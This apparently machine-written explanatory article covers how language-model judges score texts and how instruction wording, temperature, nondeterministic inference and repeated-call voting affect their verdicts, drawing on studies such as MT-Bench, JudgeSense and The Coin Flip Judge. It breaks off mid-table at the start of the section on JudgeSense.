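# How instruction wording and temperature affect the scores of language-model judges

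## What a language-model judge is and what its score depends on

A language-model judge is a large language model asked to grade or compare texts, usually ones written by other language models. It receives a written instruction and the texts, and returns a score, a label or a choice. Evaluators use these judges because tasks such as writing a travel blog post or giving advice have no single correct answer that a simple program could check, and because human graders are slow and expensive. Several groups had already tried the idea, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of it. In the study, GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers to a set of 80 two-turn questions called MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

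Leaderboards now rank models by judges' verdicts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes judges that label training data, supply the reward signal while a model learns, or pick the best of several candidate answers. In safety testing, a judge reads a model's replies to harmful requests and records whether the model complied. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested judges on tasks of this kind, including detecting phishing texts and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). People act on the score in all these uses, but it depends partly on choices the evaluators made about the judge, such as the wording of the instruction and the sampling temperature.

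### From one item to a score

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the question is how much a customer pays for five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another $295. The question and its two answers together form one *item*. The *judging instruction*, placed before the item, is the text that specifies what the judge should decide and how it should answer. Here it required the judge, GPT-4, to compare the two answers, explain briefly, and finish with A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. In its short explanation, GPT-4 added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295 instead of 280, then ended with a bracketed B. A rule that looks for the bracketed letter can then extract the *verdict*, which is that B wins. Running the judge once on one item is a *call*.

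Gu and colleagues write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material, $C$ the context that holds the instruction, $\oplus$ the way the two join, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ the model's probability distribution over the texts it might write, and $\mathcal{E}$ the resulting evaluation. Because a probability distribution sits in the middle, the same input can lead to different texts and so to different verdicts.

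The reading rule can also fail. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a rule written for one may not match the other. Biskupski and Kleber asked for verdicts in JSON, a structured text format, and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out the closing bracket. Other models answered "somewhat_similar" where the instruction allowed only "similar" and "not_similar", and some refused to grade harmful material. Evaluators must then drop the item, call the judge again or count the invalid output as a separate outcome, and the choice can matter a good deal. In one test in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed Claude Haiku separately because 82% of its outputs were invalid.

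The last step is to combine the judge's verdicts into a score. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 can rate each answer from 1 to 10. A chatbot's score is the average of its 160 ratings (80 questions, two turns each), which was 8.99 for GPT-4's own answers and 7.94 for GPT-3.5's. If the judge instead chooses between two answers, a model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, and models are ranked by win rate. An average can stay the same even when many ratings change, for example when ten rise by a point and ten others fall by a point.

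### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-guided judging

In *pointwise* judging the judge sees one text and places it on a scale or under a label. A minimal instruction might read:

> Rate how helpful the answer below is, from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Give a short reason, then the number on its own line.

In *pairwise* judging it sees two texts and picks the better one:

> Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer serves the user better? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

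*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) adds list-wise judging, in which the judge compares more than two candidates at once.

Pointwise judging needs only one rating per answer. Pairwise judging takes more calls because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. However, it can detect small differences that a coarse scale can miss. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. But pairwise results can depend on the order of the candidates. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent results in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to call the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

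*Reference-guided* judging supplies a correct or model answer, and it combines with either format. For the bookshop item a pointwise version could be:

> The correct total is $280. Does the answer below reach the same total? Reply "yes" or "no".

This means the judge does not have to do the arithmetic. GPT-4 had correctly computed $280 when given the question alone, and made its mistake only when it also saw the two chatbots' answers. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default instruction, 6 when told to solve the problem first, and 3 when given a reference answer that it had produced beforehand. These changes added a procedure or information, so they do not show the effect of rewording alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic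 AI* (2026) recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

### What evaluators actually test is a configuration

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Lowering it makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes less probable tokens more likely. Suppose a judge answers with a single letter and gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. At temperature 1, repeated calls return B about four times in ten. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so every call should return A (the next section gives the formula). In practice, results can still vary a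 little. Biskupski and Kleber ran their judges five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was 95.5% for the least consistent judge.

A model's name alone therefore does not identify a judge. Biskupski and Kleber write, "We call one model-prompt combination one judge." In their results, models with at least 32 billion parameters mostly scored best with a long instruction that asks for step-by-step reasoning, while most smaller ones did better with a plainer instruction. Feng and colleagues define a judge more broadly, including the exact model version, the instruction as the model receives it, the sampling settings, the stopping condition, the software that serves the model, and the parser that extracts the verdict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varies the rating scale, the detail of the instruction and the reasoning effort (how much internal reasoning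 the model does before its verdict) as separate design choices. Here, *configuration* means the judge model together with its instruction, temperature, answer format and reading rule.

A judge's scores can depend heavily on the rest of the configuration even when the model stays fixed. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, twice under the identical instruction. When called directly at temperature 0, it gave the same rating both times for 99.8% of the summaries. With the same summaries and instructions, but run through an agent harness (a program that wraps a model so that it can carry out longer tasks), it did so for only 68.4%. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and did not let the user see or set the temperature, so the comparison does not show which of these differences lowered the agreement.

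Evaluators do not always fix the temperature, and sometimes they cannot. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as independent judges and sent their disagreements to GPT-6 Astra. The paper specifies the reasoning effort, maximum output length and up to three attempts per request, but its pipeline sets no explicit temperature. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ran its open-weight judges at 0.15 and its commercial ones at their providers' default, because the providers' interfaces did not support 0. In the benchmark's own test, agreement moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, which suggests the mismatch had little effect there. Still, comparing the open-weight judges with the commercial ones means comparing configurations that differ in more than the model.

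### Repeating a verdict, keeping it under new wording, and getting it right

People call a judge "reliable" and may mean any of three things.

A language-model judge's *repeat agreement* is the share of items on which it gives the same verdict twice under the same instruction. *Call noise* is the disagreement that remains between calls when every setting is the same.

They may mean that the verdict stays the same when the wording changes. One pair of instructions in JudgeSense is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. Some verdicts would differ between two calls even with the same wording, so counting every item on which the two verdicts differ would overstate the influence of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore run the judge on each item four times, twice with each wording, and subtract repeat agreement from agreement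 across wordings. If a judge gives the same verdict on 95 items in 100 when the wording is repeated and on 90 when it changes, rewording has lowered agreement by five points. This change beyond call noise is the *wording effect*.

Or they may mean that the verdict is correct, which takes an outside standard such as human labels or a known answer.

Feng and colleagues use two hypothetical judges to distinguish variation across repeated calls from variation across instruction wordings. Both judges choose candidate A half the time overall. The first has an even chance of choosing A or B under every instruction. The second always chooses A under half of the instructions and always chooses B under the rest. Repeating the same call reveals the first judge's randomness, but the second judge gives the same answer every time, so its inconsistency appears only when the wording changes.

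Neither kind of stability implies correctness. If GPT-4 had chosen the $295 answer on every call and under every phrasing, it would have been entirely stable but still wrong, because the correct total was $280. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports tests of 21 judges. Among those rerun on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21, and on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the candidates swapped places. A judge with a consistent position bias can score high on repeatability because it favours the same position each time the test is repeated.

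### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. The sets can be two runs of one judge, its verdicts under two wordings, or a judge's verdicts and human labels. The trouble is that verdicts can match without the judge telling the items apart. Take 100 statements of which human graders marked 80 as true, and two judges with these invented results:

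| | Judge that always answers "yes" | Judge that discriminates somewhat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human yes, judge yes | 80 | 70 |
| Human no, judge no | 0 | 10 |
| Human yes, judge no | 0 | 10 |
| Human no, judge yes | 20 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

Cohen's kappa discounts the matches that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

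$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The discriminating judge and the human graders each answer "yes" 80 times in 100, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scales such as 1 to 5, a weighted version penalises a disagreement between 3 and 4 less than one between 1 and 5.

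If the always-yes judge is run twice on the same 100 statements, its raw agreement with itself is 100%, even if it ignores the statements. Expected agreement is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar problem with pairwise judging. An earlier version of their benchmark always listed the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" got the same score as a perfect one. The rebuilt version shows every pair in both orders, and the always-"A" judge now gets 50% right.

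Kappa is also uninformative when every human label is the same, because observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa cannot rise above zero however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues describe this problem on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers, when the loading software always put the preferred answer first. After they randomised the positions, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

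Agreement figures also depend on which items they cover. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched human votes 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Chance agreement would be 50% and 33%, so by the formula above the kappas are about 0.70 and 0.49. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 79% to 85% on the same benchmark but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. However, their raw figures leave out the items that humans called a tie. Even with chance agreement at 50%, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70, so the treatment of ties probably explains a good part of the gap.

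## What temperature does to a judge's verdicts

A language model's raw output for each possible next token is a number called a logit, and temperature enters when the software converts these logits into probabilities. For a judge whose whole answer is one token, such as "A" or "B", Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the probability of verdict $i$ as

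$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(a_j/T)}$$

where $a_i$ is the logit of verdict $i$, $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible verdicts. This function is the softmax. A small $T$ stretches the gaps between the logits and a large $T$ shrinks them.

When a judge chooses between two verdicts, A and B, the odds of A at temperature $T$ equal the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. A judge that chooses A with probability 0.60 at $T=1$ has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. At $T=0.5$ the odds become 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. At $T=0.2$ they become 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, a probability of 0.88. The formula is undefined at $T=0$, so software takes the token with the highest logit instead, and the probability of A becomes 1.

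| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability that two calls agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Temperature therefore never changes which one-token verdict is most probable, only how often the judge gives a different one. It matters most on close items. A judge that chooses A 90% of the time at $T=1$ already gives the same verdict on 82% of pairs of calls, and at $T=0.5$ on 98%.

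### What temperature 0 hides on a scale

Suppose a judge rates summaries from 1 to 5 with a single digit. At temperature 1, it has a 55% chance of giving the first summary a 4 and a 90% chance of giving the second a 4, and otherwise it gives a 3. The mean scores are therefore 3.55 and 3.90, which favor the second summary. At temperature 0, the judge always picks the most probable digit, so both summaries score 4 and the difference between them is lost.

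Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a difference. If the chances of a 4 rather than a 3 are 45% and 55%, temperature 0 gives scores of 3 and 4, although the mean scores differ by only 0.1.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the mean of the verdict distribution, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$, as the score. If the provider returns token probabilities, the evaluator can compute the mean from one call. Otherwise the evaluator has to average repeated calls. With twenty calls per summary at temperature 1, the estimated difference between the summaries with means of 3.55 and 3.90 has a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.35. The mean still depends on temperature, and at 0.5 the two means move to 3.60 and 3.99. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes an early use of the idea in G-Eval, a 2023 method that sampled GPT-4 twenty times at temperature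 1 and combined the scores.

There is some evidence that the mean is also closer to human opinion. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared the score at temperature 0 with the majority, median and mean of sampled scores on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of tasks with human ratings. All three correlated better with the human scores than the temperature 0 score did. The mean did best with every judge model and evaluation design in the study, whether or not the judge reasoned in writing first. It probably did better than the majority and median because they discard the same information that temperature 0 does.

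### Written reasoning and broken formats

Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and the software applies the temperature to every token of it. The probability of a verdict then depends on all the explanations that could lead there:

$$P_T(v) = \sum_{r} P_T(r)\,P_T(v \mid r)$$

where $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning and $v$ a verdict. At temperature 0 the judge follows a single path of most probable tokens, and that path need not end in the verdict that most paths reach.

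For example, suppose a judge opens its explanation in one of three ways. It praises the clarity of answer A 40% of the time, and then always chooses A. It points out a mistake in A 30% of the time and a useful source in B the other 30%, and in both cases it chooses B. At temperature 1, B wins 60% of the calls. At temperature 0, the judge always opens with the clarity of A, so A wins every time. If temperature changes the probabilities of the three openings as it does those of single tokens, A becomes the more common verdict below a temperature of about 0.42. Lowering the temperature of a judge that writes out its reasoning can therefore reverse its most common verdict as well as make its verdicts more consistent.

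At a high temperature, a judge's verdict may also not match its reasoning. Li and colleagues print a judge's explanations of one item at several temperatures. The item asks how likely two dice are to total at least 3, and both candidate answers contain errors. At temperature 3, the judge's explanation ends by preferring answer B, but its verdict is a tie. Li and colleagues take the tie as a sign of more thorough judging. A simpler interpretation is that random sampling at such a high temperature produced a verdict token that did not fit the preceding reasoning.

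Format failures become more likely as the output gets longer. If each token has a 99.9% chance of keeping the output readable, a 200-token output stays readable 82% of the time, compared with 98% if the chance per token is 99.99%. Raising the temperature makes misplaced brackets and missing fields more likely at each step, so it causes more failures when a judge writes a long explanation in JSON than when it writes a single letter. The softmax formula for verdicts leaves out these failures because it covers only the allowed verdicts.

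### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

At temperature 0 the software draws nothing at random, but the same request can still return different text. The differences start with rounding, because computers store most numbers with limited precision, and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

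Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, argues that identical requests to a language model can produce different results mainly because the server's load varies. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change a user's logits. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the usual calculations for running a language model return exactly the same numbers if the server processes exactly the same group of requests again.

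Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Tiny changes in the logits matter only where two tokens are almost equally probable. A one-token verdict can change at only one point, while an explanation of several hundred tokens can change at hundreds, and once one token differs, the rest of the explanation can differ too. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in code generation, where prompts that asked for concise answers gave more repeatable results at temperature 0 than prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

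A model can be made to repeat its output exactly, but it then runs more slowly. All 1,000 Feynman texts were identical when the calculations added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 on the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement. Evaluators who run an open-weight judge on their own machines can accept the delay, but users of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer repeatable output.

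Even perfect repetition would reveal little about the judge. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) ran three small open-weight judges on their own hardware, 100 times per item. At temperature 0, their reliability statistic was exactly 1 for every judge and benchmark. They call such repetition "fixed randomness". The perfect score follows from the setting, because a judge that is 51% inclined towards A and one that is 99% inclined towards A both answer A every time.

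### When users cannot set the temperature

Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. According to AWS's documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, which cover Anthropic models launched in June and September 2026, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* that ran at their providers' defaults were an early example of this limitation, which is now common.

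The effect of requesting a non-default temperature depends on the model and the software that relays the request. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to different providers, a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that the setting "will be ignored". Ignoring the setting silently is worse for research than returning an error, because an evaluator can send a temperature of 0, receive normal-looking verdicts and report in good faith a setting that was never applied.

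Evaluators also cannot always ask for a verdict without reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model always reasons before it answers, and a request to disable this returns an error. Users can only adjust how much effort the model puts into its reasoning. The one-token formula is therefore a poor guide to such a judge's behavior, even if the visible answer is a single letter. Evaluators cannot reduce this judge's call noise through temperature, but they can measure it by repeating calls and reduce it by combining the results.

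### Agreement, repeatability and unreadable output from 0.01 to 3

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of temperature on judges. They ran each item ten times at each of six temperatures (0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3), with a different random seed every time. Each of the 500 items had a question and two answers. For 350 items from MT-Bench, humans had already chosen the better answer. For the other 150, from the harder question set MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 chose the better answer after seeing the correct one, so agreement scores on those items measure a judge's agreement with another model.

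The two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-3-27B, each used three formats: pairwise, pointwise and reference-guided. In the pointwise format, the judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and the ratings decided the winner. Each format had two instructions, one asking for the verdict alone and one for reasoning first, and both required JSON. The software always sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This excludes some of the least likely tokens at high temperatures.

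The study uses three measures. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference choice. Consistency is the share of successive calls on the same item that give the same verdict, which estimates repeat agreement. The error rate is the share of outputs from which the reading rule could not extract a verdict. The table gives them in that order for pairwise judging on MT-Bench.

| Judge and instruction | T = 0.01 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
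|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next, verdict only | 0.61 / 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.84 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning first | 0.59 / 0.94 / 0.04 | 0.59 / 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.66 / 0.37 |
| Gemma 3, verdict only | 0.59 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.93 / 0.00 |
| Gemma 3, reasoning first | 0.56 / 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.86 / 0.07 |

A judge's agreement with humans hardly changes between temperatures of 0.01 and 1, the range most evaluators use. On MT-Bench, agreement changed by no more than 0.02 in any configuration. The largest change on MMLU-Pro was a fall from 0.70 to 0.64, for Qwen judging pointwise without written reasoning.

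Consistency falls more, especially in pointwise judging. As temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, it dropped by 8 to 15 points in the pointwise configurations and by 1 to 8 points in the pairwise ones. A larger drop is expected in pointwise judging because two ratings decide the winner. If both answers usually get an 8, a one-point change in either rating turns a tie into a win.

The judges were clearly less reliable at temperature 3. Their consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.93, and in the worst configuration 49% of their outputs were unreadable. Having them write out their reasoning lowered consistency further and made more outputs unreadable.

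Li and colleagues describe consistency near 1 and error rates near 0 for all configurations at a temperature of 0.01, but their figures show exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen with written reasoning had a consistency of only 0.83 in pointwise judging, and in pairwise judging 25% of its outputs were unreadable. Sampling cannot explain much of the inconsistency, because a temperature of 0.01 turns odds of 1.5 to 1 between two tokens into odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. A likely cause is the batch effects that Thinking Machines found, since Li and colleagues sent up to eight batches of 64 requests at a time.

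It is also unclear how the study treats unreadable outputs in its agreement figures. The paper's formula counts them as disagreements. On MT-Bench pairwise comparisons at temperature 3, Qwen with reasoning had an agreement figure of 0.53, and 63% of its verdicts were readable. Under the formula, it would have matched the humans on 84% of its readable verdicts, compared with 61% at a temperature of 0.01, which is hard to believe. The figures make more sense if agreement covers only readable outputs. In that case, the judge's readable verdicts became slightly worse at temperature 3, and it also lost more than a third of its verdicts because they were unreadable.

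The reported number of calls is also inconsistent. The design gives 500 items × 3 formats × 2 instructions × 6 temperatures × 10 repeats, or 180,000 calls per model, as the paper states. Two models would make 360,000 calls, but the paper reports 480,000. This may be because pointwise judging needs a call for each of the two answers, which would raise the total to 240,000 per model and 480,000 for two. The introduction mentions more than a million evaluations, but even with the two additional models in the paper, this count would reach only 960,000. The discrepancy affects the size of the study but not the rates in the table.

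Li and colleagues also estimate the average effect of a high temperature with a causal model fitted to three judges. Temperatures of 1.5 and above lowered agreement by 1 to 3 points and consistency by 10 to 17, and raised the error rate by 1 to 9. Because the researchers set the temperature and ran every combination, comparing averages would already show the causal effect. The estimate is also less useful for choosing between temperatures of 0 and 1, since both fall below the cutoff and count as low.

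### Repeated calls and the flip rate

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at single items. It used 29 questions, from coding and mathematics to ethics and roleplay, each answered by both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so the results are a stress test. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

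The main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of calls that do not give the most common verdict:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of calls, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{tie}$ are the numbers of A, B and tie verdicts. If a judge chooses A in 40 of 50 calls, its flip rate on that item is 20%. With three possible verdicts, the rate can exceed 50%. This happened on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in 44% of calls.

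The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. The judges almost always gave the same verdict on many questions, but their verdicts were close to random on some others. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini averaged 39% on coding questions, while both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge and roleplay questions.

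Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change if someone reran the evaluation. The real figure is somewhat higher, because the flip rate measures how often a call differs from the most common verdict, whereas a rerun compares two calls, either of which can differ from that verdict. Based on GPT-4o-mini's flip rates on the individual questions, two calls would disagree about 18% of the time (a repeat agreement of about 82%).

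The same judges also rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between two competing answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single rating of each answer provides very little information about such a gap. Averaging 50 ratings brings the standard error of each answer's mean below 0.1, which is often enough to detect the gap.

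### How much of the noise is left at temperature 0

Yagubyan then repeated the pairwise comparisons ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batch effects in the provider's system.

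The order of the answers may be a better explanation. The study's definition of consistency requires a fixed order, but its procedure randomised the order from call to call. If a perfectly repeatable judge always chose whichever answer came first on a certain question, it would choose GPT-4o's answer in some calls and GPT-4o-mini's in others, and its flips would look like random noise. With ten calls in random order, such a question has an expected flip rate of about 38%. Six such questions among 29 would produce an average of 7.8%, almost exactly GPT-4.1-mini's figure, and two would nearly account for GPT-4o-mini's.

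The paper doesn't break down its results by order, so they can't show whether this explanation is right, but two facts favor it. The standard instruction asked for a single label with no reasoning, so rounding could change the verdict only when two labels were almost exactly tied. And strong judges depend on order when answers are similar, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4. The figures at temperature 1 also mix flips from sampling with flips from order. Measuring call noise alone would require repeating the calls separately in each order.

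In the paper, "A" sometimes means the answer that came first and sometimes means GPT-4o-mini's answer. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred "A" on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as position bias. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer here, the result could instead reflect the model's preference for its own writing, which the paper mentions as a possible confound.

### What voting over repeated calls can do

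An evaluator can call the judge several times on each item and take the most common verdict. To find out how many calls this needs, Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 calls at temperature 1 and checked how often each sample's majority verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50.

| Calls per item | Match with the 50-call majority |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
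| 20 | about 97% |

The questions in these averages differed widely. On the 14 questions with average flip rates below 10%, three calls were enough for a 95% match. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and the study reports that even 50 calls did not reach 95%.

Probability explains the difference. If a judge prefers A with probability 0.90 on each call, the majority of three calls is A 97% of the time. If it prefers A with probability 0.60, the majority is A 65% of the time with three calls and 75% with eleven, and reaching 95% takes about 65 calls. Voting needs the most calls on items where the judge has almost no preference, and the split itself is the most informative result for these items. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark has about 14 minority verdicts and calls them "incorrect", but the study has no human labels to check them against.

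For a judge that answers with one token, voting at temperature 1 takes many calls to get the verdict that temperature 0 returns in one. With enough votes, the most probable token wins, and temperature 0 selects that same token. Voting can help when the judge reasons in writing, because different calls can reach the verdict through different reasoning.

Haldar and Hockenmaier provide the most direct comparison with human labels. Their judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with the source articles in SummaC, a collection of six datasets with about 5,200 test items. They ran each judge three times at temperature 0.6 and once without sampling. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

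| Judge | Single run at 0.6 | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority verdict did better than the run without sampling by 1.4 to 3 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the evidence is weak, because a single sampled run beat the unsampled one by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. The gain came from combining several runs. For the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, which reason before answering, this fits the account of different routes to a verdict. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, gained about as much, but its single runs also varied the most.

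All three judges were less consistent across runs on MT-Bench, where they had to compare whole conversations. Qwen3 was the most consistent, but at its recommended default temperature of 0.6, it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items.

### Why several studies find almost no effect

In other tests, temperature had little effect on how well judges agreed with a reference. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran Llama and Gemini judges at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 and found that their agreement with human ratings was largely the same at all four. The small effect in *AgentJudgeBench* was also on agreement with a reference. Li and colleagues likewise found little change in agreement over the same range, even as consistency fell.

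A judge's accuracy can stay the same while its repeatability changes a great deal, because random flips correct some errors and cause others. Suppose A is the right verdict on two items, and at temperature 1 a judge chooses A with probability 0.60 on the first and 0.40 on the second. On average it gets one of the two right. At temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is still 50%, but the chance that two runs give the same verdict on an item rises from 52% to 100%. A lower temperature improves accuracy only if the judge's slight preferences are right more often than wrong, which may not be true for pairs so close that humans disagree about them.

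*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that their inconsistency barely changed. On the harder items, intra-pair instability, which measures contradictory verdicts on the same pair of answers, stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for the smaller judge and between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger one. A second measure, which tracks violations of a consistent ranking, was almost as flat. If most contradictions come from lasting tendencies, such as a preference for one position, lowering the temperature would not remove them. The test does not measure how often identical calls disagree.

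Averaging repeated scores can also hide the effect of temperature. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a check on 30 items in which the typical spread of five repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the rank correlation between the mean scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's results are harder to reconcile with the formula. They found no common trend in reliability between temperatures of 0.25 and 1. On questions from the reading test SQuAD, Gemma's reliability rose from 0.64 to 0.77 as the temperature fell, while Llama 3's declined from 0.63 to 0.53. Their judges had to name the best of five answers by letter before explaining the choice, so repeat agreement should have risen as the temperature fell. The discrepancy is probably due to the reliability statistic,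 McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation between items the repeated runs share. It is meant for numerical scores, but the letters A to E stood for answers in shuffled order and had no numerical meaning. The judges were also small models from 2024, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence against the pattern in newer and larger experiments.

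## Asking the same question in different words

Temperature changes how the software picks a verdict from the judge's probabilities. The wording of the judging instruction can change the probabilities themselves, because the model computes them from the instruction and the item together. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. At temperature 0, it always answers "yes" with the first wording and "no" with the second. If the same rewording moves "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 on another item, the verdict stays "yes".

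Many edits to an instruction change the judge's task as well as the wording, for example by adding a rubric or replacing a ten-point scale with a five-point one. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers have to keep the question, the permitted answers and the scale fixed. Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense for this purpose.

### How JudgeSense measures the wording effect

JudgeSense has 880 items in four tasks, all taken from existing datasets with human labels.

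| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
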